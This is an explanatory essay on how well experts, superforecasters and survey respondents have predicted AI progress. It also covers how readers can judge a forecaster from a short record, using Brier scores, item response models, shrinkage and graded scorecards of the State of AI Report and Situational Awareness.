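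Other contests do not consistently favour experts either. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt began collecting forecasts of AI benchmark scores in 2021. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress in his experiment, and the actual MATH score was far out in the tail of their forecasts. In his follow-up contest for 2023, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did. This reverses the order in the 2022 tournament, so a reader who had seen only the follow-up might have concluded that expertise makes forecasts worse.

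There is also no obvious group to defer to instead. Forecasts about AI's effects depend on what the technology can do, how quickly companies adopt it, and how governments regulate it, and nobody has a long record of forecasting all three. Someone who foresaw higher benchmark scores deserves more trust about benchmark scores, but not necessarily about how governments will react, which superforecasters may still predict better.

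### The AI Digest survey

Many of the people who think superforecasters are too conservative about AI have had their own forecasts scored. In late 2024 and early 2025, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, collected predictions for the coming year from 421 people, recruited mostly through its newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI, which analysed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, describes them as fairly junior. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction.

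| Question | Starting value given | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is expert level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
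| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The median forecasts were close to the results on most benchmarks. The FrontierMath median looks the most accurate, partly because of when people answered. Partway through the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median was about 30% below the final result among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards, so the two errors partly cancelled.

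Trend lines had mixed success. Epoch AI attributes the miss on Cybench partly to people who stressed how hard the test was and did not extend its trend. On revenue, extending the trend would not have been enough. The starting figure was out of date, and the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which from the correct starting point gives at most $19.2 billion, but it grew almost fivefold.

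These forecasters were more optimistic about AI progress than almost anyone, yet they still underestimated how much customers would pay for AI. They also overestimated public concern, expecting it to reach more than three times its actual level. Calling them "too bullish" or "too cautious" would describe only one of these errors.

Respondents were also unsure about the risks. OpenAI grades the dangers of its own models. The median forecasts were a 60% chance that it would raise its grade for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three grades. Those forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, about what someone would get by forecasting 50% each time.

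Some respondents also gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. About 87% of the ranges for SWE-bench Verified contained it, but only 58% of those for revenue did. Everyone who gave a revenue range was forecasting the same number, so one surprising year for AI companies could account for nearly all the misses, even though the result looks like overconfidence by dozens of people.

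It is unfair to compare the AI Digest respondents' good benchmark medians with the superforecasters' bad ones from 2022. The tournament's participants were forecasting up to three years ahead, before ChatGPT was released, while the AI Digest's respondents were forecasting one year ahead, when ChatGPT was already two years old.

Larsen's side also cites the top of the survey's leaderboard, where people who work on AI risk did well. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, came third. But most participants were worried about AI. If three-quarters of participants share a view and it has no effect on accuracy, seven or eight of the top ten will hold it anyway.

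A fairer comparison is between entrants with different timelines. On the benchmarks, people who expected the machines described above by 2030 averaged −0.014, and people who expected them later averaged +0.059, where higher is better. The gap is tiny given that leaderboard scores ran from about −6 to 2, and it was not statistically significant (p = 0.39). The group expecting the machines sooner had made bolder benchmark forecasts, but this had little effect on their overall scores.

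The two groups may not be equally good, since one year of correlated questions would not reveal a modest difference. But the comparison does show why it will be hard to settle arguments about timelines with benchmark results. Lifland and Erdil could agree on next year's scores and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, because Erdil thinks high scores are weaker evidence that AI is close to replacing workers.

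### The expert panel in 2026

The institute that ran the 2022 tournament now surveys about 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In the panel's first three rounds, in 2025, superforecasters predicted less AI progress than experts in 26% of the forecasts that could be compared and more in 4%.

Superforecasters have since raised their forecasts of AI's importance by more than the experts have. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the same people's answers in the summer of 2025 and nine months later. Both groups rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' median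 year for AGI, if it arrives this century, was 2047, three years before the experts'.

That makes the 2022 misses a poor guide to what superforecasters think today. A reader who assumes superforecasters underestimate AI, and automatically adjusts their forecasts to compensate, could be correcting for an error the superforecasters have already tried to fix.

Superforecasters and experts may still be underestimating AI progress. When their survey opened on 20 April 2026, AI could complete software tasks that take people about 1.5 hours with 80% reliability, on METR's measure. Superforecasters expected this time horizon to reach 3.5 hours by the end of the year, and experts expected 3.4. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The panel's forecasts implied that the time horizon would double about every seven months. A trend line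 using the four-month doubling time that FutureSearch had noted that spring would have reached about 6.4 hours by December and served readers better than either group's forecast.

The two groups' forecasts for eight-hour tasks may turn out worse. The median superforecaster expected AI to reach that length in 2028, and the median expert expected it in 2030. Naam's extrapolation of METR's chart puts the length above 26 hours by September 2026. If that is even roughly right, both medians were years too late, though the superforecasters' was closer.

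The same thing happened on a question about forecasting itself. ForecastBench compares AI systems' forecasts with those that superforecasters made in 2024. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), the median superforecaster on the panel expected AI to beat that standard by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the public by 2033. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the gap had probably closed. According to Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), AI forecasters equalled or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions by November.

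In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the benchmark compares steadily improving AI systems with a human standard fixed by a single exercise in 2024. The company has an obvious stake, but the objection is reasonable. Some superforecasters on the panel had raised similar problems in advance. One pointed out that with new AI systems tested every two weeks, one would eventually pass the mark by luck. Their early date was therefore partly a forecast about the test, and they deserve credit for it as such.

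Superforecasters still look slow over a longer period. In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. Experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and reading their six-month predictions as six to 18 months would have worked well. That correction is useful for the period, but Todd worked it out after seeing the results, and it hasn't been tested on new ones.

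Averages also hide large disagreements within each group. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports low median forecasts for a hard programming benchmark, but a quarter of the superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% on it by 2030. Once such questions resolve, the institute plans to identify the most accurate individuals and examine their other beliefs.

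### From near-term accuracy to existential risk

The 2022 tournament's organisers hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose estimates of existential risk to trust. They divided participants into four groups by accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and the risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

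The more accurate participants didn't lean toward either high or low estimates of AI risk, which counts against two popular arguments. One is that superforecasters are accurate, so their low estimates of AI risk should reassure people. The other is that those who worry most about AI have shown better judgment, so people should share their worry. If either argument were strongly true, the more accurate participants should have leaned toward the view it supports.

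A weaker link could easily have escaped notice, because luck affects accuracy scores. Measuring one quantity with random error shrinks its correlation with another:

Observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of the variation in scores that comes from skill)

If, for illustration, skill accounted for 30% of the variation in scores after 38 questions, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk estimates would appear as 0.16. With 169 people, a correlation has to be about 0.15 to reach statistical significance, so the study would have had only about an even chance of detecting it. A true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.33, which the study would almost certainly have detected. The result is therefore good evidence against a strong link but not against a moderate one.

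The participants were also unusually similar in ability. Nearly all were far more accurate than the public, and a relationship that holds across a wide range of skill can disappear within a narrow one. The accuracy scores also included questions about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, so someone who believes only skill at forecasting AI matters could accept the null result and still expect the best AI forecasters to be right about AI risk.

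But even perfect foresight about AI progress would answer only part of the question. Roughly speaking,

Risk from AGI this century = chance that AGI arrives × chance that it leads to catastrophe if it does

Benchmark forecasts test beliefs about the first factor, the chance that AGI arrives. The median superforecaster on the 2026 panel already gave an 80% chance that most panel members would agree AGI exists before 2100. Raising that to 100% would increase the total risk by a quarter at most. The total risk estimate of someone who thinks AGI has a 1% chance of causing catastrophe would rise from 0.8% to 1%, while the estimate of someone who thinks it has a 20% chance would rise from 16% to 20%, still 20 times as high.

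People worried about AI can reply that the two factors are connected, because an earlier AGI would leave less time to make it safe. This is plausible, and it would make a record of underestimating AI progress more relevant to risk. How much more relevant depends on how hard the safety problem is, and no benchmark question has tested anyone's judgment of that.

Researchers do not yet know how well forecasting skill carries over to different kinds of questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes applying track records to long-range questions as an open problem, and recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six months to two years away. Alexander raises the same issue for AI forecasters. They match the best humans on ordinary questions, but nobody has established how quickly their accuracy declines on unusual ones, such as those about how one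 event would change the chance of another.

The 2026 panel will provide more evidence. In its ninth round, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, members estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population. They also forecast smaller harms and losses from cybercrime. Skill at forecasting such harms might be more relevant to predicting catastrophe than skill at forecasting benchmark scores, and the members' answers can be compared once enough of the questions resolve.

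The next large set of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The experts will gain 3.2 bits of credit relative to the superforecasters if he has, and lose about an eighth of a bit if he hasn't.

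## How to judge a forecaster when few predictions have resolved

Most people who follow AI have to decide whom to trust well before 2030. Organisers of forecasting tournaments have a milder version of this problem when they try to pick out their best forecasters before most of the questions resolve. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reviews more than 40 measures that researchers have tried for this purpose. Some make better use of the few outcomes available, and others need none.

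### Scores relative to other forecasters

A raw Brier score depends on which questions a forecaster answered. Suppose one forecaster averages 0.25 on hard questions where other people average 0.40, and another averages 0.10 on easy questions where other people average 0.05. The second has the better raw score, but only the first did better than other people on the same questions.

Subtracting the group's average score on each question corrects for this. Tournament researchers often also divide by how widely the group's scores vary:

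Standardised score = (forecaster's Brier score − group's average score) / standard deviation of the group's scores

A result of −1 is one standard deviation better than the group, since lower Brier scores are better. The researchers then average these results over all the questions a forecaster answered.

Dividing by the spread of the group's scores can reward forecasters for understating the chance of rare events. Suppose a group's forecasts cluster around 10%. Its Brier scores will vary about nine times as much if the event happens as if it doesn't, so the division gives the event only a ninth of its proper weight. Someone who believes the chance is 10% would then get the best expected score by saying about 1%. For questions about AI catastrophes, the plain difference between a forecaster's score and the group's average is safer.

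Relative scores also require other people's forecasts of the same event, made at about the same time. In the AI Digest survey, people who answered after OpenAI announced o3 knew more than those who answered before. A good relative score may mean only that everyone else did worse, as when the experts beat the superforecasters on the Olympiad question. AI commentators seldom answer the same list of questions, but a reader can often compare a published prediction with a survey median or market price from the same month.

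### Item response models

Relative scores are less helpful when forecasters choose their own questions. *An IRT forecasting model* (Bo, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two financial analysts, one covering car makers and the other telecommunications. The analysts may have no questions in common, so one may score higher only because their industry is easier to predict.

Item response models, which come from educational testing, estimate each person's skill and each question's difficulty together. In a common version for right-or-wrong answers, the chance that someone with skill θ gets a question right is

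P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply the chance of success rises with skill. An average forecaster has a θ of 0, and a forecaster one standard deviation better has a θ of 1. The table compares these two forecasters on two invented questions.

| Question | Average forecaster is right | Better forecaster is right | What a right answer shows | What a wrong answer shows |
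|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (b = −2, a = 1) | 88% | 95% | 1.1 to 1 for better | 2.5 to 1 for average |
| Hard (b = 1, a = 2) | 12% | 50% | 4.2 to 1 for better | 1.8 to 1 for average |

Getting the easy question right is almost no evidence of skill, but getting it wrong is worse than getting the hard one wrong.

Bo and colleagues adapted this approach to Brier scores, so that questions that separate good forecasters from poor ones count for more. They used data from the Good Judgment Project, the research programme that first identified superforecasters. Their skill estimates from the project's first three years predicted people's fourth-year Brier scores better than the earlier Brier scores did. *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments* presents a related model that also adjusts for the time between forecast and outcome, because most questions get easier as the deadline approaches.

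These models need a lot of data. Bo and colleagues fitted theirs to 241 unusually active forecasters, who had each answered at least 127 of the same 157 questions. When Atanasov and Himmelstein tried an item response model on people who had answered a much smaller share of questions, its skill estimates correlated at only 0.22 with accuracy on other questions, compared with 0.74 for ordinary standardised scores. The choice of model can also change a study's conclusions. *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* used an item response model to re-examine the well-known finding that teamwork and training improve forecasting ability, and interpreted the data differently.

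The best-known AI forecasters have answered too few of the same questions to fit such a model to them. Bo and colleagues' model also assumes that all the questions test the same skill, which is doubtful for a list that mixes benchmarks, revenue and elections. A reader can still use the idea by asking, for each correct prediction, how many ordinary forecasters would have got it right too.

### Shrinking a short record towards the average

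A careful forecaster shrinks a noisy signal towards the average, and a reader should do the same with a short record:

Best estimate = group average + w × (forecaster's average − group average)

w = n / (n + k)

Here n is the number of independent questions, and k is the variance of luck on one question divided by the variance of skill among forecasters. When luck matters a lot or forecasters have similar skill, k is large and the record gets little weight.

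Data from the Good Judgment Project give a rough value for k. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe an analysis of 515 forecasters that randomly split each person's questions into two sets, averaging 21.5 questions each. Scores on the two sets correlated at 0.75. If the sets have only skill in common, that correlation equals w, so 21.5 / (21.5 + k) = 0.75 and k is about 7. One question then gets a weight of about 12%, three get 30%, seven get 50% and 100 get 93%. If a forecaster has done one standard deviation better than the group on three questions, a reader should expect her to do only about 0.3 standard deviations better on the next few.

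For AI forecasters, a k of 7 is probably too low. The Good Judgment Project's volunteers varied widely in skill. If the serious forecasters in a field vary half as much, the variance of skill is a quarter as large and k rises to about 29, so three questions get a weight of only 9%. Correlation between forecasts lowers the weight further. Twenty benchmark forecasts with a correlation of 0.5 get a weight of 21% instead of 74%, even when k is 7.

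Old records also deserve less weight. The correlations between forecasters' rankings in one tournament season and the next were only 0.37 and 0.44, although a season had over 100 questions. People's skill or effort seems to change from year to year, which is a reason to discount a success from 2021 even if it involved no luck.

The reader also has to choose a comparison group. For a forecaster known for one spectacular hit, that group is everyone who attempted a similar prediction, not just those who became famous.

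### Evidence that needs no outcomes

Atanasov and Himmelstein used the same 515 forecasters to test measures that are available before any question resolves. They calculated each measure on half of a person's questions and correlated it with accuracy on the other half. Tests of reasoning and knowledge were separate from the questions. The last column below converts each correlation into the chance that the forecaster who does better on the measure is also the more accurate of two, assuming that the measure and accuracy both follow bell curves.

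| Measure | Strength of correlation with accuracy | Chance of picking the better forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Past accuracy, for comparison | 0.74 | 77% |
| Closeness to the group's consensus | 0.60 | 70% |
| Making small updates | 0.45 | 65% |
| Updating often | 0.32 | 60% |
| Reasoning tests | 0.27 | 59% |
| Political knowledge test | 0.10 | 53% |
| Self-rated expertise | 0.00 | 50% |

Closeness to the consensus is a useful sign of a forecaster's accuracy because a group's combined forecast is usually more accurate than most of its members' forecasts. Researchers measure closeness as the squared distance between a person's forecast and the group's, which is a Brier score with the consensus in place of the outcome. Even with only each person's first forecast on a question, the correlation was 0.52.

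Measuring forecasters by their agreement with peers fails when the group is wrong. Suppose that in 2022 one person had put the chance of an Olympiad gold by 2025 at 2% and another at 30%. Measured against the superforecasters' 2.3%, the first person would have looked nearly perfect. After the gold, that person has a Brier score of 0.96, which is worse than the other's 0.49. Atanasov and Himmelstein acknowledge that such measures may overlook accurate forecasters with unusual views, and a small study they cite found the measures slightly better at detecting poor forecasters than good ones. They still expect agreement with peers to be the most useful measure in a tournament on existential risk, where some questions would take a century to resolve. It may be useful for weeding out careless answers, but it is a poor way to find someone who sees a danger that skilled forecasters have missed.

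Once some questions have resolved, "contribution scores" can measure how much the group's accuracy falls if one member drops out. Forecasters score highly when they add useful information that the others lack. A forecaster who repeats what 19 others said will score near zero, however accurate she is.

Frequent small updates are a good sign partly because people who make them are following the news. By that standard, it counts in the AI Futures Project's favour that it publishes revised dates every few months, whichever way the dates move. But most of the tournament questions lasted a few months, so the same may not hold for longer forecasts. An event that overturns a forecaster's model of AI may justify a large revision, and a forecaster who knows that observers admire small updates can easily split a large one into several.

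The quality of written reasoning is a weaker guide, with correlations with accuracy of about 0.1 to 0.3. In the studies that Atanasov and Himmelstein review, more accurate forecasters were more likely to compare an event with similar past ones, weigh opposing considerations and write longer explanations. People who wrote more about the future tended to be slightly less accurate. That last result is not a good reason to mark down a scenario writer, whose subject is the future, but a reader can reasonably ask which past cases support each step of the scenario.

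In this sample, people with advanced degrees were no more accurate than others, and those who rated themselves as experts were no more accurate than those who didn't. Tetlock found that "foxes" outperformed "hedgehogs" among political experts, but this did not hold in these open tournaments. The evidence comes mostly from volunteers who forecast world politics and economics and knew that organisers would score them. It is uncertain how far it applies to people who write essays about AI, often without probabilities.

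### Grading claims after the fact

For most AI commentators, the only available record is what they have published. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of AI research, business and politics, is unusual in making predictions each year and grading them publicly the next. It has graded 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025 as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The success rate is 48% if only full hits count, 57% if partial hits count as half, and 67% if they count in full.

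None of these figures means much alone, because the forecasts didn't include probabilities. The State of AI Report argues that a coin toss is the wrong benchmark because most of its forecasts are about events unlikely in any given year. That is fair for many of them, but at least four of the correct forecasts were that little would change, including that Nvidia's challengers would not weaken its position and that self-driving cars would remain largely in development.

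The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) gives the wording of each forecast and the reason for its verdict. Some forecasts were so vague that they could hardly fail, such as one from 2018 that a lab in China would make "a significant research breakthrough". Precise forecasts sometimes got generous grades. In 2021 the report predicted that small models would match the best score on an image-recognition test with a tenth of the parameters. The model it counted as a hit scored 89.53%, against a target of 90.88%, and had about a fifth of the parameters. Other grades were harsh. A forecast that Nvidia would announce a strategic relationship with a company working on AGI got only partial credit because Nvidia had invested in several such companies.

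OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro estimated odds for the latest ten forecasts before the outcomes were known, and *2025 state of ai report and predictions* (2025) reports that the expected number of hits was 3.1. The State of AI Report later counted two hits, five partial hits and three misses. The total is 2 if only full hits count, which is below the expected number, and 4.5 if partial hits count as half, which is above it. But if the forecasts are independent, the standard deviation of the number of hits is about 1.4, so neither total is good evidence of skill or of its absence.

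One of the two hits is also open to dispute. The forecast was that "a major AI lab" would return to releasing its best models openly in order to win over the US administration. The evidence was mainly releases or commitments by Poolside, Nvidia and Reflection. The writer who collected the odds had said in advance that at most five labs counted as major and that xAI was the only realistic candidate, which would make the forecast a miss. The same writer set up prediction markets on the ten forecasts and used the report's own verdicts to settle them, so bettors were partly predicting how the graders would interpret the wording.

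A forecast's wording can also differ between copies. *2025 state of ai report and predictions* quotes one forecast as "Trump issues an unconstitutional executive order to ban state AI legislation". The version on the State of AI Report's site requires the Supreme Court to find the order unconstitutional. President Trump issued an order against state AI laws that December, but the Court had not ruled it unconstitutional when the report graded the forecast as a partial hit. Under the shorter wording, a grader who thought the order was unconstitutional could have graded the forecast as a full hit.

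The State of AI Report found that its forecasts up to 2024 scored 75% on industry and 38% on geopolitics, with half credit for partial hits. The geopolitics figure comes from only four forecasts. If k is 7, as for the tournament volunteers, the best estimate of the geopolitics rate rises from 38% to about 51%, close to the overall rate of 59% at the time.

It also found that many misses were early rather than wrong in direction. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become part of the US-China trade war within a year. That didn't happen in time, but chips were central to US export controls by 2022. A reader can reasonably learn something from a forecast that comes true late. But someone who rechecks the misses should also check whether any hits later reversed, because rechecking only the misses can only improve the record.

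An essay has no fixed list of predictions, so the choice of which claims to score matters even more. In *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". Two years later, one reader posted a scorecard of eight major claims.

| Claim | Verdict in mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| Models outperform college graduates across knowledge work by 2025–26 | On track |
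| Computing power and algorithms each improve about threefold a year | On track |
| Investment accelerates towards a trillion dollars | On track, ahead of the essay |
| Open models fade and secret algorithms give the US a lasting lead | Wrong |
| AGI by 2027 | Open |
| A US government AGI project by 2027–28 | Open |
| An intelligence explosion in 2027–29 | Too early |
| Superintelligence and a decisive advantage in the 2030s | Too early |

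This looks like three successes and one failure, though "on track" does not always mean resolved. The grader discussed two other claims without giving them verdicts. The essay sketched AI revenue of about $100 billion a year, but the most generous count in March 2026 was about $60 billion. It also described a shocking leap in ability, but people did not seem shocked. Counting both claims as failures would make the tally three successes and three failures.

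Whether the prediction about open models was right depends on how one reads the essay. The grader read it as predicting that open models would fall far behind, but in mid-2026 they were only about three to six months behind. On a narrower reading, it predicted that the very best models would stay proprietary, and they did. A commenter thought the prediction was a miss but not a clear one, and the grader conceded that the margin wasn't huge. With the narrower reading and the original list, the score becomes four right and none wrong.

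The grader was open about these choices and acknowledged that every such scorecard is biased toward concrete claims because they are the easiest to grade. Two of the successes here are closely related, since they concern growth in investment and computing power. They are good evidence that Aschenbrenner understood where the industry's money was going, but much weaker evidence about whether governments will take over AGI projects.

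### Working through one hit

A forecaster's false alarms can matter more than the correct warning that made her famous. Suppose there are three types of forecaster, and each either warns or stays quiet before a given period.

| Type | Share of forecasters | Chance of warning before a real event | Chance of a false alarm in an uneventful period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discerning | 10% | 60% | 5% |
| Always alarmed | 10% | 90% | 90% |
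| Ordinary | 80% | 5% | 5% |

A forecaster warned of an event, and it happened. Multiplying each type's share by its chance of warning gives 0.06 for discerning, 0.09 for always alarmed and 0.04 for ordinary. Dividing each by their total, 0.19, gives the probability that she is of that type: 32%, 47% and 21%. The chance that she is discerning has tripled, but she is still more likely to be always alarmed than discerning, much as Denrell and Fang would predict.

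Suppose a reader looks up what the forecaster said before three earlier periods in which nothing happened. For each period, the reader multiplies each type's figure by that type's false-alarm rate if the forecaster gave a warning, and by one minus that rate if she didn't.

| Earlier record | Discerning | Always alarmed | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 32% | 47% | 21% |
| No false alarms | 60% | 0.1% | 40% |
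| One false alarm | 51% | 15% | 34% |
| Two false alarms | 2% | 97% | 1% |
| Three false alarms | Below 0.1% | Above 99.9% | Below 0.1% |

One false alarm does little harm to the forecaster's reputation, but two almost destroy it. A second event would help distinguish discerning forecasters from ordinary ones. If she had no false alarms, the chance that she is discerning would rise from 60% to 95% if she warned of that event too, and fall to 39% if she did not.

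Most readers care more about whether a forecaster's next warning is right than about the label she gets. If real events occur in 10% of periods, a warning from a forecaster with no known record has a 14% chance of being right. After one hit, if the reader knows nothing about her false alarms, her next warning has a 13% chance, because the hit makes it more likely both that she is discerning and that she warns all the time. If the reader finds that she raised no alarms in the three uneventful periods, the chance rises to 45%.

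These results depend on the starting shares. If only 2% of forecasters were discerning and 88% were ordinary, the chance that she is discerning after one hit and three quiet periods would be 21%, not 60%. Her silence counts as evidence only if she was publishing forecasts at the time. A forecaster who gives a 2% risk of disaster every year has not raised a false alarm each time a year ends safely, so readers should score such forecasts as probabilities.

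### Steps to take after a hit or a miss

The same reasoning applies to a real forecast. In 2025, the State of AI Report predicted that a Chinese lab would overtake the US-dominated frontier on "a major leaderboard". In July 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3 took first place on a web development leaderboard, and the report counted its prediction as correct. Someone deciding how much more to trust the report could do the following.

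1. Recover the original wording. The forecast was about one leaderboard, so retelling it as "China would overtake the US in AI" gives the report credit for a much bolder claim. It is also worth checking the date and whether the wording changed later.

2. Count the misses and the rivals. This was one of ten forecasts. If they were independent, GPT-5 Pro's odds implied a 99% chance that at least one would come true, so the existence of a hit is no evidence of skill. Other people may have made the same prediction, or predicted the opposite for good reasons.

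3. Compare probabilities. GPT-5 Pro had given this forecast a 74% chance, while traders on Manifold had given it 34%. The report gave no number. If it meant 70%, the hit favours the report over the traders by about 2 to 1, and very slightly favours GPT-5 Pro over the report. Even if the report had been certain, its advantage over the traders could not exceed 2.9 to 1.

4. Update the specific claim before the person. The result is direct evidence that Chinese labs can lead in at least one kind of task. It is weaker evidence that they will have the best model overall, which the writer who collected the odds had offered to bet heavily against. Trust in the report's forecasts about model rankings can then rise a little, and trust in its forecasts about elections hardly at all. A reader who has already become more optimistic about Chinese labs because of Kimi K3 should not do so again just because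 a forecaster who was optimistic about them now seems more credible.

5. State future updates in advance. The possible updates have to balance. Suppose a reader gives a 30% chance that a forecaster is discerning and a 20% chance that her next prediction will come true. If success would raise the 30% to 50%, failure must lower it to 25%, because 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 25% = 30%. Someone who plans to raise the figure after a hit but leave it alone after a miss will come to trust almost anyone.

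The reader who graded *Situational Awareness* did something similar by saying what would reverse each verdict. For example, the verdict on open models would go back to "open" if those models fell more than about 18 months behind for two generations in a row. Readers can try this with the State of AI Report's nine forecasts for 2027. One is that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a dispute rule that assigns liability for purchases made by AI agents. That is clear enough for a reader to give it a probability now and decide what would count as a hit or a miss. Another reads, in full, "AGI 2027", so a reader would first have to decide what would count as AGI.
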